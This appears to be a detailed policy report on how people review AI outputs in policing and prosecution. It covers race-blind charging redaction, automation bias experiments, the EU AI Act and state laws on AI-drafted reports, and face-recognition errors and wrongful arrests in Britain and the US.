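Since 2025, section 741 of California's Penal Code has required prosecutors to make their initial charging decision from a police narrative that omits people's names, descriptions of skin colour and explicit mentions of race or ethnicity. Prosecutors then review the full file and must document and explain any change to that decision. The process resembles a two-step version of LSU-E.

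Half of California's 58 counties reported using bc2, a free program that its developers tested in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood, 2026). Five counties said they were not complying with the law. The program converts a police report to text. A language model, GPT-4.1, then finds the narrative and replaces race-related details with labels such as "Victim 3". If the model changes much else in the text, the program rejects the result and tries again. Prosecutors used bc2 in at least 119,030 cases in 2025.

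Walia and colleagues ran bc2 on 1,067 police reports, had a stronger model search the results for leaks, and used a sample of human checks to correct that model's errors. A name, a mention of race or a description of skin colour appeared in 3.3% of the redacted narratives, compared with 98.2% of the originals. With its first prompts, the program missed police shorthand such as "B/M" for a Black man, and 30% of narratives still contained something on bc2's own redaction list, which is longer than the state's. Revising the prompts after testing cut that to 6.7%, though the true rate may be slightly higher because the researchers used the same reports to find the faults and measure the improvement.

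General privacy software is a poor substitute. OpenAI's Privacy Filter left at least one name in 67% of the narratives. Prosecutors' offices reported incomplete redaction in 0.7% of the reports that bc2 processed, but that figure includes only the leaks somebody noticed.

A reader may still be able to guess a suspect's race from other clues. Walia and colleagues had the model Grok 4.3 rate the clues in 1,445 reports, then used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was White. The table shows how often the prediction would rank a randomly chosen non-White person as more likely to be non-White than a randomly chosen White person from the same county. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

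| Information available | Score |
|---|---|
| Full narrative | 0.82 |
| Narrative after the redactions that California requires | 0.70 |
| Narrative after bc2's wider redactions | 0.63 |
| Only county data, the alleged offence and basic features of the text | 0.53 |

The wider redactions, which include addresses, neighbourhoods, businesses, hairstyles and eye colour, remove 43% of the signal that the state's rules leave above the bottom row. These figures assume that the software catches everything it targets. An experienced prosecutor may also be better or worse than a model at guessing race. Walia and colleagues would keep a victim's words in African American English because the prosecutor needs the victim's exact words, so dialect can still reveal race. They also warn that prosecutors in a county where most suspects belong to one group may assume that every suspect does.

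There is little evidence that redaction changes charging decisions. In 2021, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues reported that charging rates barely changed after a large district attorney's office adopted an earlier version of the tool. They also found little sign of unequal treatment before adoption, so the office may have had little bias for redaction to remove. Walia and colleagues describe the wider evidence of racial bias in charging as mixed. They have completed a randomised trial of redaction's effect on charging, but did not publish the results with their September 2026 paper.

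An office could also give the redacted narrative to a model that drafts charging memos, instead of giving it the full one with an instruction to ignore race.

### A first pass without the case story

If a model receives a camera still together with a witness statement, it may report a gun in the picture because the statement mentions one. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, tested a way to prevent this kind of error on 499 images of scenes that defy common sense. Each image came with a question and a false sentence supporting the answer most people would expect.

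In the simplest version, the model received the image, the question and the false sentence together. In a two-step version, it first described the image, then received a second request containing the description, the question and the sentence, but not the image. Lai and Huang ran the two-step version twice, once showing the false sentence from the start and once withholding it until the second step.

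| Model | Everything at once | Two steps, sentence visible throughout | Two steps, sentence withheld at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 7.9% | 63.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 66.7% | 81.8% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 41.7% | 75.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.3% | 71.7% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.3% | 64.0% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 77.8% | 64.5% | 68.0% |

For GPT-5.1, most of the gain in accuracy came from splitting the task, and withholding the sentence added another 20.5 percentage points. The second step also mattered, because the first description scored only 49.7% when graded as an answer on its own. Withholding the sentence helped five of the six models but hurt Kimi-K2.5. Qwen3-Instruct did best when given everything at once.

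GPT-5.1's 7.9% is close to a worst case. When a different model wrote the false sentences for 100 of the images, GPT-5.1 scored 68% when given everything at once and 85% in two steps. The other three models in that test did better when given everything at once.

The design also favoured the image, because the second request told the model to prefer a confident description over a conflicting sentence, and the image was always right. In a robbery case, the still may be blurred and the witness may be correct. But the two-step version also made all six models more accurate on the main set when the sentence was true, so the gain did not come only from rejecting false text.

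None of the images were police evidence, and newer models have replaced those tested. An office that wants to use this method should first try both versions on its own model, using stills whose contents it knows. If it adopts the two-step version, it should keep the first description in the file so that a reviewer can see whether the gun appeared in the description before or after the model received the statement.

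### The dispute over sequencing

LSU-E combines two ideas, withholding irrelevant information and putting the rest in a sensible order. Oberlader and Verschuere tested what happens when people receive irrelevant information late instead of not at all. Their 308 participants, mostly lay people, used a standard risk checklist to assess a fictional man who had served four years in prison for raping a colleague. They learned that the correct result was a below-average risk of reoffending, then said whether their own assessment would be the same, higher or lower.

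One group saw only the facts that the checklist required. A second group also read unfavourable details, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim, before filling in the checklist. A third group read those details after learning the checklist result.

| Group | Departed from the checklist result |
|---|---|
| Never saw the extra details | 48% |
| Saw them at the start | 76% |
| Saw them after the checklist | 72% |

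Nearly all the departures were upwards. Withholding the details made a large difference, but delaying them made almost none. With about 100 people in each group, the true benefit of delay could still be as large as 16 percentage points. However, the departures were slightly larger on average in the third group than in the second, so their size is not evidence of a benefit.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride published a critical commentary, which Oberlader and Verschuere summarise in their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025). According to the reply, the main objection was that an experiment that only delays irrelevant information does not test LSU-E, which excludes it altogether. Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also objected that real assessors never learn the correct checklist result, and that the design could not show how people's thinking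 changed as new details arrived.

Oberlader and Verschuere answer that psychologists who assess offenders usually cannot exclude any information, because there is little guidance on what counts as relevant and German law requires them to assess each case individually. They gave participants the correct result so everyone would start from the same number. They also accept that their experiment tested only one part of LSU-E and researchers still need to test the rest, including the log of changes, on experts.

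The main objection holds for LSU-E as its inventors describe it, and the 48% figure supports their advice to exclude irrelevant information. But many agencies will be tempted to adopt only the delay, because it is easier, and the experiment is evidence against doing so. It is weaker evidence about the order of relevant information, such as showing a face before its similarity score, because the late details were meant to be irrelevant. Even that is debatable, since a participant could reasonably have thought that details irrelevant to the checklist still mattered to the man's overall risk.

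Order may also matter little when the later information is decisive. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants judged the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound, where an autopsy reveals relatively little about it. They relied more on the circumstances of the death than on the autopsy, whichever they saw first, and changed their earlier conclusions to fit the circumstances.

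### When context makes the answer more accurate

Those participants may have been right to change their minds. A single gunshot wound may look much the same in a suicide and a murder, so someone who must name the manner of death needs to know the circumstances. Context also helped in Lai and Huang's results, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8.6% of the questions correctly from the image alone and 29.3% when it also had a true sentence about the scene. A blanket rule against context would therefore make some judgements worse.

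For a face comparison, the objection must be that even irrelevant facts can improve the examiner's results, which can be true. As an invented example, suppose two candidates look equally like the man in the still, one of them is the robber, and in 70% of such cases the robber is the one with a past conviction. An examiner who can't tell the faces apart will be right half the time by guessing, and 70% of the time by picking the man with the conviction.

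But the detective already knows about the conviction and could reach 70% without the examiner. If she believes that the examiner looked only at the faces, and that such a match quadruples the odds of guilt, she will raise her odds from 7 to 3 to 28 to 3, or about 90%. The examiner has become more accurate, but the detective is overconfident because she has counted the conviction twice.

A detective can compare the faces and write down the result before seeing the conviction, even if they need it to decide which man to visit first. This takes a few minutes and gives the prosecutor a judgement that the conviction did not influence.

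An office can ask a model the same question twice, in separate conversations, once with only the relevant material and once with the whole file, and label each answer with what the model received. A prosecutor can then treat the first answer as evidence about the narrow question and the second as an opinion on the case, without combining them.

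## Training, warnings and explanations for reviewers

Case managers and second examiners cost money, so many agencies will first try measures that do not change what information each person sees. A police force can add a warning to a screen in an afternoon, or spend an hour teaching officers about automation bias, without reorganising anybody's work. Some of these measures have reduced errors in trials, but most of those trials were in medicine, aviation or recruitment, and reviewers who check more do not always decide better.

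### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, a person follows the system, or relies on its silence, without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, the person knows that evidence and follows the system anyway. Suppose the charging memo in our robbery example recommends prosecution, but the file contains the receipt that puts the suspect across town. A prosecutor who signs without opening the file shows the weak form. One who reads the receipt and doubts the memo, but signs because the software is usually right, shows the strong form.

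Neither label fits a reviewer who had no realistic chance of finding the evidence. If an office allows 90 seconds per file, reviewers miss evidence because of their workload.

In experiments, people have followed AI advice that went against their own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a trust game in which people first judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought this very unlikely, 6% cooperated themselves when they had no advice, and 44% did when advice labelled as AI recommended cooperating. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

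Researchers can measure the strong form by counting how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement, a method that *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) traces to a 2012 review. Rosbach and colleagues did this with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in images. In 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts replaced their own view with the system's 67 times, which made 29 estimates better and 38 worse.

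One objection is that an expert who is unsure of her own estimate is sensible to defer to a good system. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is too high whenever it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. Their example is a loan officer who accepts a high-risk label although he knows the system's data include too few people with irregular incomes. The objection still has force in any single case, since nearly half of the pathologists' switches were improvements. Showing that a reviewer defers too much requires many cases with known answers.

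The distinction matters for choosing a remedy, because sending a reviewer to the file does not help if she has already read it.

| Measure | Aim | Form it could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a system's failures | Realistic trust | Both |
| Warning | More checking | Mainly weak |
| Personal accountability | More effort | Mainly weak |
| Confidence display | Trust that varies with each output | Mainly strong |
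| Explanation | Easier checking | Both, but it can worsen either |
| Having to give reasons | Slower acceptance | Both |

### Training

In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) summarise older experiments on training. In a flight simulation, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than both an untrained group and a group that was only prompted to verify. Working in a crew gave no protection against the bias. In simulated process control, trainees who saw the system fail during practice relied on it less afterwards.

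Early successes may make reviewers less likely to catch a tool's later errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A police force that introduces a tool by demonstrating its easiest successes could create the same problem.

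Training on failures alone can make people too reluctant to use a system, so exercises should also include correct outputs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with the general public. The cadets abandoned their own answer for wrong AI advice in 3.9% of cases, against 9.0% for the public, but they were no less reluctant than the public to follow correct advice. Cadets differ from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison can't show that training caused the difference.

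### Warnings that the system makes mistakes

Kupfer and colleagues tested a warning in recruitment. Their 93 participants, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one. One group read a warning that similar systems make errors and an instruction to check all relevant information. For the first job, members of this group opened 15.2 detailed pages on average, compared with 8.3 in a group given only basic instructions.

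The warned group did not choose reliably better applicants. For the first job, they picked 4.39 of the five best applicants and the other group picked 4.10. For the second, they picked 4.39 and the other group 4.46. But the warned group rated their own decisions more highly. There was little room for improvement, but some of the extra checking was also misdirected. For the second job, the only clear increase was in the use of chatbot transcripts, which could not reveal the dashboard's errors. Similarly, a prosecutor who reads that "AI can make mistakes" might reread the memo and never open the phone records.

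Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had more success in a simulated medical task. In their first experiment, 175 students classified invented tissue samples by the colour of most of the cells. The AI gave wrong advice on ten of the 60 samples, and those ten all had the same mix of colours. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy.

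Students without this information made more errors on the ten samples as the task went on, while informed students stayed steady and ended up with clearly fewer. The "80% correct" and "20% wrong" groups did not differ reliably, so the experiment is weak evidence for one wording over the other. The uninformed students later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, not far from the true 17%, so they had noticed that it made mistakes but still followed many of them.

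Vicente and Matute then switched the AI off and gave everyone 25 more samples to see whether people would repeat its mistakes unaided. In the first experiment, there was no reliable difference between the groups at that stage. In the second, a general warning about AI errors and biases did reduce how often people repeated the AI's mistakes. In the third, the warning gave some protection, but people with AI help still made more errors than people who worked without it. Each later phase was part of the same task, so the experiments don't show whether a warning still works after a month of daily use.

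In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consider risk scores in sentencing only if warnings about the scores' limitations were attached, as ProPublica reported. In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The warnings changed participants' risk estimates and confidence, but they didn't change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying who would reoffend within two years. Simpler language and information about the scores' low accuracy made essentially no difference.

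Stronger measures changed decisions but did not improve them. Participants who received feedback, rewards for accuracy and striking graphic warnings followed the advice less, especially when it was closer to the truth. They were lay people deciding on bail, and a judge passing sentence may react differently. Still, the study is the most direct test of a safeguard that a court has ordered, and it gives no reason to think the safeguard works.

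### Personal accountability

In another flight simulation, Skitka and colleagues made some participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants overlooked fewer problems and followed wrong advice less often than those who were accountable for a different part of the task or not accountable at all.

Kupfer and colleagues did not find the same benefit of accountability in their recruitment experiment. A third group read that the law required them to verify the dashboard's assessment, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. They opened 10.5 detailed pages for the first job, not reliably more than the 8.3 opened by the group with basic instructions, and they did not make better choices. Perhaps a notice creates little accountability, or perhaps everyone in a laboratory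 already expects to be assessed. Kupfer and colleagues also cite research in which people performed better when they were responsible for how they decided, but not when they were responsible for the outcome. That fits poorly with the flight simulation, so it remains unclear whether reviewers should answer for how they decide or for the outcome.

Accountability at work can also encourage people to follow the software, as it may have done with Kentucky's bail recommendations. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment tools particularly reliable but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk. If a judge has to justify only departures from a recommendation, following it is safer for her career. An agency could avoid that imbalance by asking reviewers for the same short justification whether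 they accept or reject the output.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display should lead reviewers to trust strong outputs more than weak ones. In one of her face-matching experiments, Ng showed people the AI's labels alongside scores for how different the two faces were. The scores did not help people adjust their trust when the labels were wrong, and had no effect on decisions. Participants in Mueller and colleagues' experiment did become more cautious when a score was near the threshold, but the system they used never made a mistake.

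A confidence score can expose errors only if wrong outputs tend to score lower than correct ones. Two strangers who look very alike may get a high score, and showing that score makes the false match more convincing. Before showing reviewers confidence scores, an agency should test them on cases with known answers, including the strongest false matches it can find.

### How explanations can help or mislead

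An explanation gives the reviewer something to check, but it can also make an output more persuasive. If a model's reasons are equally convincing when it is right and when it is wrong, reviewers will wrongly overturn fewer correct outputs but miss more errors. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) found that explanations of any kind raised citizens' trust, perhaps because people saw that the authorities had made an effort. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an older experiment in which explaining why an automated aid might err increased participants' trust in it, even though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

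Detailed reasoning may not help experts notice a wrong answer either. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a language model's answer and tried again. When that answer was misleading, their second attempts often failed to improve on their first or were worse. Seeing the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce this effect.

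Explanations are more useful when they make checking quick. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, people looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar, tasks where a reader can verify a marked route or a corrected word almost at a glance. They accepted the fewest wrong suggestions with full explanations, more with partial ones, and the most with none.

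Some police documents allow the same kind of check. If a draft statement says that the cashier had a clear view of the robber, a link to that moment in the recording lets an officer test the claim in seconds. But checking a paragraph on why the evidence supports a charge can take as long as reading the file. Links also do little to help an officer notice what a draft leaves out.

In the closest test with police officers, *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch officers scenarios in which a mock AI system advised them where to intercept fleeing suspects. Some officers also read a reason for the advice, for example that robbers often escape by the highway. The reasons had no significant effect on trust, but officers trusted advice more when it matched their professional judgement, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale.

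That makes blind obedience less likely, but officers may also accept an error that agrees with their own theory. The experiment measured trust and agreement, not whether officers spotted wrong advice, and the reasons given were generalisations that nobody could check against the case. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a predictive-policing study with retired officers, explanations that combined text and pictures raised the officers' stated trust, which is no benefit if the system is wrong.

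### Making reviewers stop and give reasons

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept an answer. They may have to commit to their own judgement first, or say why the AI might be wrong. Bucinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs on 199 online workers making decisions about nutrition. People relied less on wrong AI suggestions with these designs than with simple explanations. The designs helped most among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

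According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In an office with a backlog, irritated staff can type "agree with the analysis" in every box.

*AI Watchdog* describes a newer experiment that is closer to the work of courts, with 373 people and psychiatric assessments of the risk of violence. None of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations, and they failed particularly among people with a low need for cognition. The risk of violence is harder to check than the contents of a meal, so slowing reviewers down may achieve little if they have no better evidence to consult.

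Experiments on volunteers could also exaggerate the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the clearest automation bias among online workers with no stake in the task, and little or none in studies of experts doing realistic work. Police and lawyers have more reason to be careful than these workers. But in the mammogram experiment, experts doing a familiar task followed most of the wrong suggestions.

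### Reflection machines and defeaters

Jovchevski and colleagues propose two tools aimed mainly at strong automation bias. A reflection machine shows the reviewer questions about an output, such as whether another interpretation fits or what the system may have missed. In the robbery, it could prompt the prosecutor to explain how the suspect got from the shop on the receipt to the scene of the crime. A defeater displays a reason to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater identifies a weakness in the basis for the output, such as a still too blurred for reliable matching. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different conclusion, such as the receipt.

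Both could also address the weak form, because they bring up evidence that the reviewer hasn't looked for. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for this purpose. They acknowledge that reviewers may answer the questions mechanically, that too many alerts could overwhelm people or lead them to ignore every alert, and that some decisions are too urgent for reflection. They support the tools with philosophical arguments and related research, but report no trial in police or court work.

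A defeater also has to find the contrary evidence. A model that missed the receipt when it wrote the memo may miss it again when it looks for objections. An office could run a separate search of the original file for evidence against the charge, and keep the memo out of that search. Even then, a screen with no objections might reassure a prosecutor more than it should, and she would again be relying on the system to find any problems.

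### When a cheap measure is worth using

A warning costs almost nothing, so even a small benefit would justify it, and an agency can introduce one long before it can hire a case manager. But a warning also does harm when it makes reviewers suspicious enough to reject correct outputs. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, reviewers missed half of the 50 errors and overturned 3% of the correct answers, which left about 53 errors. Suppose a warning cuts the miss rate to 40% but raises the wrong-overturn rate to 5%. Reviewers then miss 20 errors and add about 48, for a total of about 68.

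The warning could still be worthwhile. If all outputs are reported face matches, and a false match is ten times as bad as a lost lead, the warning would reduce the harm from the equivalent of 278 lost leads to about 248. For reports of "no match", the warning would increase the harm from 305 to about 495.

Before introducing a warning or a training course, and again soon afterwards, an agency can measure how often reviewers catch planted errors and how often they wrongly reject correct outputs. It should repeat the test some months later, because staff may stop reading a warning that appears on every case.

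## Legal duties to review AI output and how police carry them out

Most laws on reviewing AI output require a person to check it, and some also cover the person's training or the records to keep. Few require an agency to measure how many errors its reviewers miss. Britain is an unusually good test of such rules because its police kept using a face recognition algorithm after tests had shown it to be biased, on the grounds that trained people checked every match.

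### What the EU AI Act asks of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act sets special duties for "high-risk" uses of AI. These uses include searching a database for a face caught on camera, evaluating the reliability of evidence, estimating the risk that someone will reoffend, and helping judges interpret facts and law. Programs that draft police reports are not on the list, so whether the duties cover such a program depends on what else it does.

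Article 14 is addressed mainly to developers, who must design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and decide to disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a problem that laws seldom name. But awareness alone may not help much. Kupfer and colleagues found that a warning led people to open more pages but not to choose better applicants.

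Article 26 requires organisations that use a system, such as police forces, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. When police search recorded footage for a face, they must document each use in the case file, and they may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely" on the result. An officer can easily meet this last rule on paper by glancing at the two faces, agreeing with the software and saying that the decision also rested on her own judgement.

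The Act's strictest rule on review applies to biometric identification at a distance, which includes running a still from a shop camera through a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. "Separately" might mean that the second person works without knowing the first result, but the Act doesn't specify this. If the second reviewer knows the first result, the second check may catch few extra errors.

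The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force searching for a kidnapper at night, with only one trained examiner on duty, has a fair case for acting before a second person can check the match. But the exception is not limited to emergencies, and a wrong match can do more damage in a police investigation than almost anywhere else.

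These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, moves the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring older systems into line, unless the developer significantly changes the design sooner. Even once the duties apply, the Act sets no maximum miss rate for reviewers.

### State laws on AI-written police reports

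Two American states have passed laws on AI tools for drafting police reports, which the AI Act does not name. Utah's 2025 law requires a disclaimer on any police report written wholly or partly with generative AI, and the author must certify that they have checked it for accuracy. California's SB 524, in force since January 2026, similarly requires the report to name the AI program and the officer to sign to verify that they reviewed the contents and that the facts are true.

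California also requires the agency to keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report. An audit trail must identify the person who used the program and any recording the program worked from. As of July 2025, Draft One did not keep first drafts. A first draft lets a defence lawyer see that the cashier's "clear view" of the robber came from the software, and it lets an agency count its officers' corrections.

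Neither the signature nor the draft shows which errors the officer missed. SB 524 does not require agencies to compare reports with recordings, but its audit trail makes the comparison easier by identifying the right recording.

### The bias in Britain's police database

British police usually require more than a signature to confirm a face match. They use the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million searchable custody photographs, to identify people in images from cameras, phones and social media. A trained operator compares the candidate photographs with the image being searched. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it and must look for other evidence before acting. The government's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the database's algorithm describes search results as intelligence, not evidence.

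The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a British measurement institute, carried out those tests. At the setting police used, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. But NPL also measured how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a wrong face. At a low match threshold, the results differed greatly between groups:

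| Person in the probe image | Searches that returned a wrong face |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of wrong matches. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that police leaders raised it after learning of the bias in 2024, but restored the old setting after forces complained about losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the lost results were surely correct, and a force investigating a rape has good reason to want them. Nobody has published how many were correct, so we cannot tell how many sound leads the police gained for each innocent person they brought under suspicion.

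The government published NPL's results in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office had bought a new algorithm that could run without significant differences between groups, but it was not ready for use. In the meantime, the government relied on what it called "manual safeguards". Police reissued their training and guidance, and the *Summary* describes police as "confident" that the safeguards protected the public from the bias.

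Reviewers can reduce the number of wrong matches without making the system any fairer. If police search for 10,000 White people and 10,000 Black people, none of whom is in the database, then at the rates in the table, four searches for White people and 550 for Black people will return a wrong face. If reviewers reject 90% of the wrong faces in each group, an average of 0.4 errors will remain for White people and 55 for Black people. A Black person will still be about 140 times as likely to be linked to somebody else's photograph.

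The two groups would be equal only if reviewers missed fewer than one in 1,000 of the wrong faces in searches for Black people, while still missing one in ten of the others. That is implausible, especially as people tend to find faces of another race harder to compare. The Home Office could reasonably reply that the total matters too, and that careful review would spare 495 of the 550 people wrongly returned. But it published no miss rate for its operators or investigators, so no one could check whether they caught closer to 90% or 50% of the wrong faces.

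### What the inspectors found

The government asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine how forces used the database. Its report appeared on 11 November 2026. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police made 291,341 searches in the year to 31 March 2026, and that 74% returned at least one possible match.

According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's account, some investigators did not know that facial recognition results were "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting. Others did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a match that they took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that some users had uploaded probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, which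 made reliable matches less likely.

These findings weaken the government's argument because the investigating officer was supposed to be the second safeguard, after the trained operator. The investigator knows the operator's result and sees mostly correct matches, which would make it hard for any second reviewer to spot a wrong one. If she also believes that the match is evidence, she has little reason to look for a mistake.

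The report does not show that the safeguards usually fail. It refers to "some investigators" and "a small number of cases", so the process may work well most of the time. But about 216,000 searches a year return a possible match, and if officers relied too heavily on only one in 1,000 of those, more than 200 cases a year would be affected. The inspectors also found gaps in forces' search logs, so there may be no record of some of these cases.

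The data protection regulator had found similar weaknesses a few months earlier. It audited a sample of forces and found mixed compliance with data protection law, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces did better with live cameras than with searches of recorded images. The regulator called for urgent improvements in senior oversight, staff training, record keeping and checks for accuracy and bias.

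### The plan of 4 November 2026

A week before the inspectors reported, the government announced a new legal framework. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology. Police would have to follow a legal code of practice, and every technology they used would need independent testing for bias by age, gender and race. The Home Office describes the new algorithm for searching recorded images as highly accurate and without bias, and plans to make it available to forces from 2027.

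A fairer algorithm should help the groups in NPL's table more than further guidance would, because it addresses the problem at its source. However, it will not correct an investigator who mistakes a lead for evidence, and the announcement requires tests of the technology but not of the people who review its output. Officers may trust the new system more because the government has called it unbiased.

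William Webster, Britain's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan but listed several gaps in it. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asked what the commitment to "meaningful oversight" will mean in practice, whether the new body will have enough resources, and which safeguards Parliament will write into the law itself rather than the code of practice. The answers should come with the Police Reform Bill.

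### One wrongful arrest, check by check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* lists at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false face matches, as of March 2026. Most of the people misidentified were not White, but one recent case involved a White grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail.

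Police in New York mistakenly arrested Trevis Williams in April 2025 after a delivery man exposed himself to a woman in Manhattan. The New York City Police Department (NYPD) treats a face match as a lead that does not justify an arrest by itself, so several people had a chance to catch the mistake. The table combines details from The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* with Maria Cramer and Kashmir Hill's 2025 account in The New York Times.

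| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Examiner reviews the search results | The examiner chose Williams from the possible matches for a grainy camera still |
| Witness looks at a photo line-up | The woman picked Williams |
| Police compare him with the description | She had described a man of about 5 ft 6 in; Williams is 6 ft 2 in, but police arrested him anyway |
| Police check where he was | Phone data put him about 12 miles away, but this did not prevent the arrest |
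| Prosecutors review the case | They continued after his lawyers told them of evidence that he was elsewhere |

Williams spent two days in custody, and the case was eventually dismissed. The police had technically followed the rule, because they had a witness as well as a match. But the witness was a poor check on the software, because a face search selects people who look like the person in the probe image. An innocent man who reaches a line-up this way is therefore likely to resemble the culprit more than the other men in it do.

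In an invented example, witnesses pick a guilty suspect out of a line-up 60% of the time. They pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if he looks no more like the culprit than the others in the line-up do. Being picked then multiplies the odds of guilt by six, which raises a 50% chance of guilt to 86%. If the innocent suspect closely resembles the culprit, witnesses might pick him 40% of the time. Being picked then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 60%. A detective who overlooks the resemblance would still put that chance at 86%.

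Detroit changed its rules to deal with this problem as part of a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face search. Officers may not arrest someone based on a match followed directly by a line-up. They must have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold the line-up. This rule is more useful than a general reminder that a match is only a lead, because it rules out a specific kind of confirmation.

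The height difference and the phone data were better checks than the line-up, because the software had not selected Williams on the basis of either. Both pointed to his innocence, but someone had to give them more weight than the facial match and the identification.

Britain has had similar cases. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, for a burglary in a city he had never visited, about 100 miles from his home, and held him for nearly ten hours. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the software had confused him with another man of South Asian heritage who looked "10 years younger". A person comparing the pictures is there to notice discrepancies such as an apparent ten-year age gap.

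### Checks that staff skipped and training they did not have

A policy can require review without ensuring that it happens. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that the NYPD ran about 26,000 face searches and that roughly 8,700 of them, a third, were done without a supervisor's check. A report by New York City's Department of Investigation, published on 17 November 2026, found that the NYPD largely complied with the city's law on surveillance technology. According to The Chief, the report also found gaps in the NYPD's training, oversight and record keeping for face recognition.

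A 2023 audit of seven federal law enforcement agencies by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gives the fullest figures on training. All seven agencies had started using face recognition services without requiring any training. They reported about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022, about 60,000 of them made with no training requirement in place. At the FBI, 196 staff had used one of the services, but only ten had completed the bureau's face recognition training. FBI officials had told others in government that the training was compulsory for some users, but the bureau only recommended it.

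These figures don't measure how many mistakes the untrained staff made. Training also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the passport officers did no better than students. But an agency that wants courts and the public to trust its reviewers because they are trained should at least be able to prove that they are. The FBI's training records contradicted the assurance that its reviewers were trained, and it took an outside auditor to discover this.

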